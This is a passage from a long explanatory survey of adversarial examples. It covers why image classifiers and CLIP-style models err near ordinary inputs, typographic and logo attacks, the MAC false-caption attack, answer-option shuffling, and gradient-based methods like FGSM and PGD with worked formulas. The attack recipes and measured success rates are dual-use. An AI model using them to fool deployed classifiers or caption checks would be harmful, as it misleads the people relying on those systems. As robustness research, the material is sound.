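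Ford and colleagues tested several networks by finding the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time on each test picture, then searching for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to a picture of a panda, one network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The flat-boundary formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong answer found an error at only 0.024, where the network classified the panda as an indri, a kind of lemur. These searches can miss closer errors, so the true distances may be smaller.

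A measurement on MNIST suggests that decision boundaries are not flat everywhere. Cao (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, altered a handwritten 0 so that a network classified it as other digits, then sampled 10,000 random points from a small cube around each altered image. The network classified most of these points as 0. If the boundary were flat, at least half of the points around a misclassified image would be misclassified too, so the misclassified region must be curved or narrow at that scale.

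The noise argument shows that nearby errors can be explained without a strange decision boundary. It doesn't explain why a network makes errors on noisy pictures, or why its errors under attack tend towards one particular class.

### Patterns that people do not use

A network's errors on inputs close to a photograph may come from something it has learned correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, although people neither see nor use them.

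They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. Suppose, for example, that the task is to tell cats from dogs, and that two features each take the value +1 or −1:

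| Feature | Agrees with the label | Average of y·f(x) | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Faint pixel pattern | 90% | 0.80 | −1.00 |

Ear shape and the faint pattern in every picture are both useful features, but only ear shape is robust, because an attacker can reverse the pattern within the budget but cannot change the shape of an ear. Ordinary training optimises only for correct answers on ordinary pictures, so it favours the pattern.

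To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled. They altered each training picture slightly until a trained network assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that everyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their ordinary labels. They used CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photo collection.

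| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. With random targets, the visible content of a picture had almost no connection with its label, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. Fixed targets are a harder test because the visible shapes also predict the training labels. If all dogs carry the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call every ordinary dog a cat. The network still classified about 43.7% of the ordinary pictures correctly, so it had relied heavily on the perturbations.

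Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network that had been trained to resist attacks. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures had good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they rebuilt the pictures from an ordinary network's features instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The weakness therefore came from the data as well as the training method.

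Some of the accuracy in the relabelling experiment might come from slight visible traces of a cat that a perturbation towards "cat" adds to an image. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh measured this leakage for the random targets and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. They also cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial inputs that do not exploit useful features and from which no network can learn a good classifier. These inputs show that faint patterns cannot be the whole explanation, as Ilyas and colleagues accept.

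Researchers also disagree about whether these patterns should count as features of the world. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) criticises the account for looking only at the data, and compares the features across different ways of training a network. The line between what people and networks can see is also blurred. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion, cites experiments with two kinds of adversarial images in which people agreed with the machine's label at rates well above chance.

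### Shortcuts and thin coverage

A feature can also predict the label throughout the training data but fail elsewhere. If every ostrich in a training set stands on dry grass, a model can get the right answer from the grass, and it may miss an ostrich on a beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises evidence that networks tend to pick up whichever features are easiest to learn, including backgrounds and textures, as long as these are enough to give correct answers in training. In an extreme case, researchers add noise that is easier to learn than the objects in the training pictures, and networks trained on those pictures do very badly on ordinary ones.

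Models learn shortcuts where the training data cover the possible inputs thinly. If every ostrich in the training set appears with grass, training does not penalize a model for ignoring the bird. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that, in the task with two spheres in 2,000 dimensions, a model can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of one in a hundred trillion.

The ostrich on the beach is a case of natural distribution shift, in which the inputs a model meets in use differ from those in training. Nobody has looked for the model's weak point. An attack is a search for the worst input within a budget. Ford and colleagues give a separate measure for each:

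Robustness to a shift: the probability that a random input from the new source is not an error
Robustness to an attack: the probability that an ordinary input has no error within distance ε

A model can cope well with the shift from clean to noisy pictures and still do badly against an attacker. In the worked example, the model is right on 99% of the noisy copies of a picture. If its decision boundary is flat, an attacker allowed to make a change of length 0.24 still succeeds on every picture with that 99% rate.

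A shortcut does not by itself explain why errors lie so close to ordinary pictures. Turning grass into sand takes far more than 16 brightness steps per value, so a model that relies on grass may be hard to fool with a small perturbation. Shortcuts matter for small perturbations when the feature is faint, as some textures are. A faint pattern can predict the labels of unseen pictures from the same source, like the patterns in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, and still be a shortcut that fails when the source changes.

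### Features that share directions

Recent work looks for the cause inside the network. Networks appear to represent a concept such as "striped" as a direction in the space of their internal numbers, and how far the numbers extend in that direction indicates how strongly the concept is present. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. Networks can represent more concepts than that by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. It works because most concepts are absent from most pictures. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that a network reads for concept j as

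aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other concepts i

where aᵢ is the strength of concept i, vᵢ is its direction, and vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap of two directions. The second term is interference. Suppose 1,000 concepts overlap with "elephant" by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. An ordinary picture that contains ten of them at full strength changes the elephant reading by at most 0.5, and usually by much less, as the signs differ. An attacker who changes all 1,000 by only 0.02 each, with the signs chosen to match, raises it by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1. The network then reads a full-strength elephant.

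Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which they could compute the true class of any altered input. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the true class. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any attack budget they tried. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched those the overlaps predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). An older explanation is that small changes add up because networks respond almost linearly, but unlike the overlaps, it does not specify which directions will be sensitive.

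They then tested vision transformers, a common type of image network, and narrowed the last layer before the classification. With 2 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps predicted well which other classes an attack would push up or down, with a correlation of 0.89, but with 10 dimensions the correlation was 0.16. The narrowest network classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the widest, so on CIFAR-10 the mechanism is clearest in a model that is not very accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy changed little, and the correlation still fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened. Narrowing is not always necessary, because stronger weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small, reduced the dimensions that a network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

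In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial inputs. They varied the amount of superposition in toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip at one particular arrangement. Training the toy networks against attacks reduced superposition. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, so they measured it indirectly by how well a second network could separate ResNet18's internal numbers into features. The second network did this better for versions of ResNet18 trained against attacks. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean pictures did, which is consistent with attacks changing many features slightly.

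Gorton and Lewis interpret the relabelling experiment differently from Ilyas and colleagues. They think a perturbation towards "cat" is a mixture of fragments of useful features that happen to overlap with "cat" inside the network, and that a new network can learn from the mixture because it contains those fragments. If they are right, the same feature could be robust in a network with enough dimensions to keep it separate. If the faint patterns are instead in the photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, a network with more dimensions will still learn them.

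Current evidence does not settle whether superposition causes these errors in large networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that in deep networks they found correlations between attacks and overlaps in the final layer, but did not trace the features in earlier layers. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes without a way to change it in a real network.

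### Would more data help?

Suppose developers could collect any number of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Effect of more ordinary photographs | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Errors move farther away, but the number needed grows with the size of the input | A classifier suited to the data, such as one that rounds |
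| Geometry | Helps only as far as it lowers the error rate | Errors gathered in regions far from most inputs |
| Faint patterns | Little or none, because the patterns predict new photographs too | Training that penalises reliance on them |
| Shortcuts | None if the new photographs share the old bias | Photographs that break the link, such as ostriches on beaches |
| Superposition | No direct effect | More internal dimensions, or less overlap |

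The entries for superposition follow from the mechanism. Neither Stevinson and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis tested how more data affects a network.

The geometric argument implies that moving errors farther from ordinary inputs requires a much lower error rate. In the worked example with noise, doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 would require the error rate on noisy copies to fall from 1 in 100 to fewer than 2 in a million. More training data can sometimes remove the errors entirely. In the spheres experiment, the network that squares its coordinates learned every weight correctly and had no errors left when given an unlimited supply of points. The more conventional network still had errors close by after 50 million points, so the benefit of more data depended on the network's design.

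The two explanations that conflict most sharply are a shortage of examples and faint patterns. In the two clouds of Schmidt and colleagues, with every entry of θ equal to 1, each entry of the input is a robust feature, because a shift of at most ¼ cannot reverse an average of 1. The classifier is vulnerable only because it has estimated its weights poorly, and more examples correct them. More pictures of cats and dogs would not stop a classifier from relying on the faint pattern, because they would only confirm more precisely that the pattern is right 90% of the time.

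If Ilyas and colleagues are right, part of the error zone would remain even with unlimited training data. They prove this for a case with two classes, each a cloud of points that is wider in some directions than in others. A classifier that has learned the exact centre and spread of both clouds is still vulnerable, and more examples would not help because it has nothing left to learn from them.

In such a case, the gap is between what the model learned and human judgement. Few ordinary photographs show dogs with a strong cat pattern, so these photographs hardly determine the right answer for such dogs. People decide the answer by looking at the ears.

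The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that this part of the zone exists, because a network could not reach 63.3% accuracy on unseen pictures by learning accidental patterns in one training set. The experiment does not measure how large this part is, and the drop to 47% on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures is good evidence that a shortage of examples matters too. The two findings are compatible. Ordinary training does not penalise a network for using faint patterns, however many photographs it includes. A network trained to avoid those patterns has to rely on the remaining features and may need many more examples to learn them well.

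The kind of data developers add therefore matters. More ordinary photographs leave the faint pattern as useful for predicting the label as before, but the pattern no longer predicts the label in altered photographs that carry the label a person would give them.

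## Which errors come from learning to match images with text?

Unlike the classifiers in the last section, which learned from labels, the image encoders in many multimodal models learned from captions. Contrastive training only requires an encoder to pick each picture's caption out of a batch, which it can do almost perfectly while missing much of what the picture shows. Some attacks exploit the resulting errors with visible changes, such as a printed word, a logo or a reworded caption, instead of hidden noise.

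### What contrastive training rewards

Take a batch of N pairs. Let xᵢ be the embedding of the i-th image and yᵢ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1, so that the product xᵢ·yⱼ is higher the closer the two lie. CLIP's loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ (log pᵢ + log qᵢ)
pᵢ = exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ)
qᵢ = exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xⱼ·yᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image i, out of the N captions, and qᵢ is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption i. The number t sets how strongly the probabilities concentrate on the closest match. The loss approaches zero as all these probabilities approach 1.

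Suppose a batch has three pictures, with the captions "a dog chases a cat", "a woman rides a horse" and "a boy feeds a goat". The encoders register who appears in a picture or caption but nothing about who does what to whom. Each picture scores 0.9 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other two. With t = 10,

p₁ = e⁹ / (e⁹ + e¹ + e¹) ≈ 0.9993

All the other probabilities have the same value, so the loss is about 0.0007, and further training would change almost nothing. But these encoders would also give the first picture a score of 0.9 with "a cat chases a dog". This mistake raises the loss only if the same batch also contains a picture of a cat chasing a dog, with its caption. The probabilities for those two pairs then drop to about 0.5, and each pair's loss rises to about 0.69. A batch drawn at random from a huge collection will seldom contain two pairs this similar.

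SigLIP, a later model from Google, uses a different loss, which treats each combination of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question (Iablochnikov and Rogachev, 2024, *Attacks on Multimodal Models*). The false captions still come from the same batch, so the swapped caption is just as unlikely to appear.

Trained models make this kind of mistake. *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture of a baby on a bed, reaching for the keys of a laptop. CLIP gave a higher score to a caption saying that a bed sits on the baby than to the correct caption.

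### What do web captions leave out?

CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and most of the captions were written by people who weren't trying to teach a model. Many captions are vague enough to fit thousands of pictures. If a caption mentions just a beach, representing the number of people on it lowers the encoder's training loss only where that helps to tell this picture from others. The loss also counts every other picture in the batch as a mismatch, including other beaches that the caption would fit.

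Web images also leave out most unusual arrangements. They show many babies on beds but hardly any beds on babies, so the two nouns are nearly always enough to infer the arrangement. An encoder that ignores word order can therefore match such images with their captions almost as well as one that uses it.

Captions can also teach a model to rely on the wrong feature. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) point out that web captions often describe what is present in a picture instead of what is important. A company's logo may appear beside its products so often that the logo alone predicts the caption. They cite a similar case from ImageNet, where pictures of cartons often contain Chinese characters, and models classify other pictures with such characters as cartons.

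The best-measured distortion comes from text printed in the images. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software over the 1.99 billion images of LAION-2B, a public collection of images and captions from the web. Text appears in 54.6% of the images, and in 61% of those the caption repeats at least one of the printed words. Counting near-matches in spelling, about 30% of all caption words are printed in the accompanying image. Lin and colleagues call captions that repeat printed text "parrot captions". A model can match them to their images by reading the text, without recognising any object.

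LAION-2B's filtering probably made this worse. Its collectors kept an image-text pair only if OpenAI's CLIP gave it a similarity of at least 0.28. When Lin and colleagues painted over the text in images, the average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over similar areas chosen at random lowered it only to 0.326. A filter based on CLIP therefore favours pictures with their captions printed on them, and later models learn from what the filter kept. In CC12M, a smaller collection assembled without CLIP, the share of repeated caption words was 17% by the same count. The two collections also differ in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

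### Is the modality gap a weakness?

Contrastive training rarely places a picture and its caption at the same point, although it should. Liang and colleagues reported in 2022 that image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation they called the modality gap. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains why training can leave this gap in place.

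They draw three images and three captions as points in a plane and show that the loss is close to zero whenever each point's partner is nearer than any other candidate, even if the partners do not touch. In the version of the loss they analyse, similarity depends on squared distance. If all captions move away from the images by a length g, at right angles to the directions in which the images and captions vary, every squared distance between an image and a caption grows by g². This multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by the same factor, which cancels, so the loss does not change.

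The gap between image and caption embeddings exists before training, because untrained encoders put images and captions into two tight, distant clusters. Chowers and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training first flattens each cluster along the line between them. Once the clusters are flat, each caption's pull towards its own image and its push away from all the images cancel along this line, so the gap remains even as the embeddings align in the other directions.

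Researchers tested whether the gap between image and caption embeddings makes a model fragile by adding random noise to the caption embeddings and measuring how often an image's nearest caption stayed the same. Moving the captions towards the images made the answers more stable and left accuracy unchanged. This is because noise in two captions tilts the boundary between them, and the tilt shifts the boundary more the further the images are from the captions. Closing the gap also helped when the researchers rounded the embeddings to save storage and when they reworded the text. They conclude that the gap is a flaw for anyone who wants a robust model.

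This result does not apply to an attack on the image. Chowers and colleagues also prove that moving all the captions at right angles to the directions in which they differ never changes which caption is nearest to any given image embedding, including one that an attacker has produced. If the altered ostrich picture is nearest to "a photo of an elephant" before they close the gap in this way, it still is afterwards. Their main experiments test random noise, rounding and rewording, but no perturbation optimised to mislead the model.

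Real gaps are also not exactly at right angles to the captions, so it matters how they are removed. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that a single direction accounts for at least 94.4% of the squared distance between the average image and the average caption in CLIP and SigLIP models. Subtracting the images' average offset in that direction changed 27% of classifications. It turned 5.8% of the pictures from wrong to right and 7.8% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. When they instead subtracted the full average of each modality, accuracy rose by 2.5 points. They conclude that the gap is neither helpful nor harmful in itself. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) goes further and treats the specialisation of a model's parts for images or text as a useful feature, although it cites work in which modality gaps hurt video understanding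 and object detection.

This work shows that the gap is linked to instability under random changes, mostly to the text, but not that it makes crafted images more effective.

### Words and logos that override the picture

In 2021 Goh and colleagues found units inside CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. That suggests a simple attack, known as a typographic attack, in which someone writes the wrong name on the picture. Sun and colleagues describe the general weakness as one kind of input, such as text, dominating another. In a typographic attack, even the text enters through the image encoder.

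Iablochnikov and Rogachev measured the effect on a ViT-B-16 CLIP model. They pasted the plain name of one of two target classes onto about 3,000 test images from Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. An attack succeeded if the model chose that class.

| Share of the picture covered by the text | Target "cake" | Target "homer-simpson" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.6% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 38.0% | 17.0% |
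| 40% | 61.1% | 63.9% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 87.6% |

The model never chose these classes for the same pictures without a patch. A label covering 60% of a photograph hides much of the object, which makes any mistake more likely. But hiding the object would not by itself turn most of the mistakes into "cake", so the word must determine which wrong answer the model chooses. The experiment is too small to give a general rate because it used two target words and one main model.

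Qraitem and colleagues removed the doubt about hidden objects with a stricter criterion. They also widened the attack to logos, other graphics and text that does not spell the target class. Their search has three steps:

1. Collect about 87,000 candidate artefacts from CC12M, and sort them into plain text, graphics that contain text and graphics without text.
2. Paste each artefact at random positions onto pictures of other classes, using only ten pictures per class, and keep those that most often produce the target answer.
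3. Try the best artefacts at several positions and keep the best position for each.

They then tested the result on new pictures. An attack counted only if the model gave the target answer with the artefact in place and the correct answer with a blank mask over the same area. The tasks were to judge a person's gender, age group or smile, an aircraft's model, and the country where a photograph was taken. Each artefact was a tenth of the image size.

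The highest success rates were 90% for single artefacts and close to 100% for some combinations of text and graphics. Plain text worked best and graphics without text worked least well. The artefacts also show how loose the learned connections are. The misspelling "senors" made the model more likely to label faces "senior", brown logos made it more likely to label them "brown hair", and red-and-white designs made it more likely to label photographs "Japan". Finding such artefacts requires only the model's answers, not its gradients.

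CLIP was the most vulnerable of the models. SigLIP and LLaVA did moderately better, and Qraitem and colleagues suggest that LLaVA benefited from further training on a smaller, cleaner dataset with few logos. Larger CLIP models were more vulnerable to text than smaller ones, perhaps because they are better at reading it.

Using text is reasonable for some of these tasks. A person guessing which country a street photograph shows would also look at the shop signs. The mistake is treating a word pasted over the picture as part of the scene. A word pasted over a photograph of a face is no evidence of the person's age.

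The models in both studies date from 2023 or earlier. Many later systems build on encoders of this kind, so the error is still relevant, but we can't tell from these rates how often a commercial model from 2025 or 2026 would fail.

### False captions that score as matches

An attacker can also leave the picture alone and change the text. Ahn and colleagues built a benchmark for this called MAC, short for Multimodal Adversarial Compositionality. A language model receives a correct caption and rewrites it so that the new version is false but matches the picture better in the attacked model. A rewritten caption must pass four tests:

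- The attacked model gives it a higher similarity to the picture, video or recording than the original caption.
- Three separate language models agree that the original caption does not imply it.
- It differs from the original by fewer words than half the length of an average caption, which is about five words for pictures.
- It follows the instructions and avoids trivial solutions, such as inserting "not".

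One caption that passed was "A baby is sitting on a bed and accidentally typing an email". CLIP gave it a similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.34 for the original caption about reaching for the keys.

The main rewriting model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model. On its first attempt, without special training, its rewrites beat 28.5% of the original picture captions, but only 6.9% of the rewrites passed all four tests. Most of the rewrites that beat the original were therefore paraphrases, changed too much or broke the rules in some other way. Ahn and colleagues then trained the model on its own successful captions, chosen for variety, and allowed it four attempts per caption.

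| Attacked model and material | Size of the test set | Beats the original caption | Passes all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, pictures | 25,010 captions | 47.9% | 42.1% |
| LanguageBind, videos | 1,000 captions | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| LanguageBind, sound recordings | 4,080 captions | 60.3% | 52.9% |

LanguageBind also matches text to video and sound, and its results suggest that the weakness is not limited to images. False captions selected for their effect on CLIP also passed all the tests on SigLIP in 29.4% of cases, and on BLIP, another image-text model, in 19.8%.

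The second test is limited because a caption can add something that the original doesn't imply and still be true. For example, a baby reaching for a laptop's keys may well be typing by accident. Ahn and colleagues checked the test on 50 video captions, with five people per item, and found close agreement on which captions contradicted each other (an F1 score above 0.9, where 1 is perfect). This suggests that the test is reliable for clear contradictions, but some of the 42.1% may still be accurate descriptions.

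The benchmark also tests which of two captions a model rates as the better match for the same picture. This is directly relevant to search and to automatic checks that use CLIP to decide whether a caption fits, but it does not show that a text-generating model would produce the false caption itself. The attacked models are again older ones, including CLIP, SigLIP and BLIP, so the results are better evidence about this way of matching than about current chatbots.

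### Shuffled answer options

One attack that looks similar has a different cause. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023) changed only the order of the options in multiple-choice questions about pictures. They tested 13 vision-language models on four sets of 1,145 to 14,233 questions each. If a model chose a wrong option in any order tried, the attack succeeded and the model lost the point for that question.

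| Model | A-OKVQA, original order | A-OKVQA, every order | SEED-Bench, original order | SEED-Bench, every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 77.9% | 55.4% | 53.7% | 28.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.3% | 47.3% | 61.5% | 19.0% |
| Emu2-Chat | 81.9% | 63.7% | 62.1% | 38.0% |

All 13 models lost accuracy on all four collections. Zong and colleagues stress that more than half of the results fell below chance, which they put at 25% for four options. That comparison is too harsh, because a model gets credit only if it is right in all 24 possible orders of the options, and someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never do that. Even a model with a 97% chance of being right in each order, independently of the others, would be right in all 24 only 48% of the time. The drop shows that the answers depend on the order, which they shouldn't, but it overstates how often a single shuffle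 would cause a mistake.

The same thing happens with text-only models. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 64.8% to 40.4% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and Llama2-7B fell from 61.8% to 8.2% on yes-or-no questions. Two options have only two possible orders, and independent guesses would be right in both 25% of the time. A score of 8.2% means that the model often chose the same position regardless of which answer was there.

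Zong and colleagues argue that a bias toward certain answer positions cannot explain all the errors. When they always put the right answer in the same place, Llama2-7B's accuracy on MMLU stayed above 25%, whichever of the four places they used, but it fell to 6.2% under the full attack. These figures are hard to compare, though, because the first is an average over questions in one arrangement and the second uses the worst arrangement for each question. As Zong and colleagues suggest, the order of the wrong options may also matter.

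Models that never learned to match images with text make the same error, so contrastive training is not needed to produce it, whatever the exact mechanism. The language model is the more likely source. The vision-language models tested date from early 2024 or earlier, and larger models within a family were generally more stable, so these figures are a poor guide to models from 2025 and 2026.

### Which errors have researchers traced to the data?

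To test whether a particular error comes from the training data, as Sun and colleagues suggest, one would change only the data and see whether the error changes.

Lin and colleagues came closest to this with printed text. They trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large subsets of LAION-2B, with the same settings, and tested them on ImageNet photographs. The results for one type of image encoder were:

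| 12 million training pairs | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 31.4% |
| Only images without text | 37.0% |
| Only images with text | 12.9% |

The models trained only on images with text were the best at matching a word to a plain picture of that word, and the worst at recognising objects. A further comparison showed that object recognition suffers mainly when captions repeat the text in the images. With 3 million training pairs whose images all contained text, object recognition accuracy was 13.2% when the captions repeated none of the printed words, about the same as for a random subset. It fell to 1.3% when every caption word was printed in the image.

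Lin and colleagues trained a model on 100 million pairs after removing every image in which text-detection software found text. Its average similarity between a word and a picture of that word was 0.16, compared with 0.32 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.37 for a version trained on LAION-2B. Its accuracy on ImageNet was also lower, at 52.6% compared with 63.3% and 66.6%, but the other two models had learned from 4 and 20 times as many pairs. Removing text also made a model worse at reading. BLIP correctly answered 13.7% of the questions in a test that requires reading after training on images without text, compared with 19.1% after training on images with text.

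These experiments show that the training data cause the ability to read, but they do not measure how often a written label overrides an object. A person can read "cake" on a photograph of a dog and still see the dog. The attack works only if the model reads the word and also fails to distinguish a picture of a cake from a picture that says "cake". Contrastive training on parrot captions plausibly produces this confusion, because it can reward the model equally for matching either kind of picture to a caption about cake. Confirming this would require running the typographic attack on Lin and colleagues' matched models.

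The evidence on logos is weaker. Qraitem and colleagues compared existing models trained on LAION with models trained on DataComp, which is more carefully filtered, and found the DataComp models only slightly more robust. DataComp's filters aim at image quality and relevance and do not specifically remove text or logos, so the two datasets barely differ in the suspected cause. The explanation is still plausible, because the artefacts came from a web collection and often resemble things that appear with the target class.

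The three-pair example suggests that putting the swapped captions into the batch could protect a model against false captions. NegCLIP, a variant of CLIP, was trained this way. When Ahn and colleagues selected captions to fool NegCLIP, they still succeeded in 40.8% of cases, almost as often as against CLIP. The two models also differ in size and training data, so this is not a controlled test. The attack can also replace or add words, and training on swapped captions teaches a model little about those changes.

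## How is a misleading input built when the model can be inspected?

An attacker who can read a model's parameters can calculate what to change in an input to mislead the model, whereas finding a misleading logo or misspelling takes trial and error. For every pixel value, the model's gradient gives the direction in which a small change makes the answer worse, and the attacker can change all the values at once.

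### Many small changes that add up

Take a very simple model that chooses between "dog" and "cat" with a weighted sum of the pixel values:

score = v·x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

A positive score means "dog" and a negative one "cat". The picture has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. Changing any single value by 8/255 moves the score by only about 0.00003.

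Suppose the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value with a negative weight by the same amount. All the small effects then point the same way:

Changes aligned with v: 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.72
Random signs, typical size: √150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

The dog picture's score falls from 2 to −2.72, so the model labels it a cat. Half the budget would have been enough to change the label. Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because about as many raise the score as lower it.

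*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if a linear model has n weights, one per input value, with an average size of m, an attacker who can change each value by up to ε can move the score by εmn. Larger pictures have more values, so n grows while ε stays the same. In practice the weights may shrink as n grows, to keep ordinary scores at the same size. If they shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the attacker's effect still grows with √n.

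Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a model that uses a weighted sum to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Allowing each pixel to change by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large change, but they consider it fair for these images because nearly all the pixels are black or white, and people can still read the altered digits.

### Where the linear argument falls short

Although a deep network is not a weighted sum, Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it behaves much like one for small changes in the input, because designers choose components that respond almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. In many networks, the output is exactly a weighted sum within each small region of inputs, and the weights change from one region to the next.

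If the argument held exactly, a picture and its altered copy would lie in the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces on the line between the two and found many. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, the line towards the altered picture crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. Using the gradient at the original picture to estimate the gradients further along the line gave a mean error above 250%. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

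A poor linear approximation can be good enough for an attack, because the attacker needs only the sign of each weight, and some of the signs can be wrong. If 60% of the signs in the dog example were right and 40% wrong, the score would still move by a fifth of 4.72, or 0.94, which is nearly 80 times the effect of random signs. The linear argument explains well why small changes can add up, but it does not accurately describe how a network behaves between the original picture and the altered one.

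### From one step to many

To attack a network, the attacker replaces the score with the loss, which measures how badly the model's answer fits the correct one. Developers compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters in order to train it. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input. Call this gradient g. For a small change δ,

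L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each δᵢ may be anything from −ε to ε. To make the sum as large as possible, the attacker sets every δᵢ to ε if gᵢ is positive and to −ε if it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient, so it takes about as much computation as one step of training. On MNIST digits with a budget of 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

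One large step relies on a gradient that may be out of date before the step ends. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where gₜ is the gradient at the current picture xₜ, α is the step size, and Π returns the picture to the allowed region if the step has left it. With a budget on each pixel value, this return is simple. Suppose a red value of 120 has a budget of 8 brightness steps, so it must stay between 112 and 128. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 117, and moves 3 at a time. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value goes to 120, 123 and 126. The next step would take it to 129, so Π sets it to 128. If the gradient later changes sign,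 the value can come down again.

The loss of a network has many separate peaks within the budget, so this kind of attack could easily get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original picture, so a single gradient step from there would have missed them. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks, though they accept that isolated higher peaks may exist.

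For an undefended network, the number of steps often matters little. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step attacks on a small network that sorts pictures of clothing into ten classes. The loss climbed quickly and then levelled off, and the network already mislabelled most of the pictures after the first step, which used a quarter of the budget of 0.1. The network classified 91.61% of ordinary pictures correctly, but it got none of the 10,000 test pictures right when Durgule ran the attack from three random starts per picture. The network and its 28 by 28 pixel pictures are tiny by current standards, so these figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence about larger models.

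### Why does raising the loss lead into the error zone?

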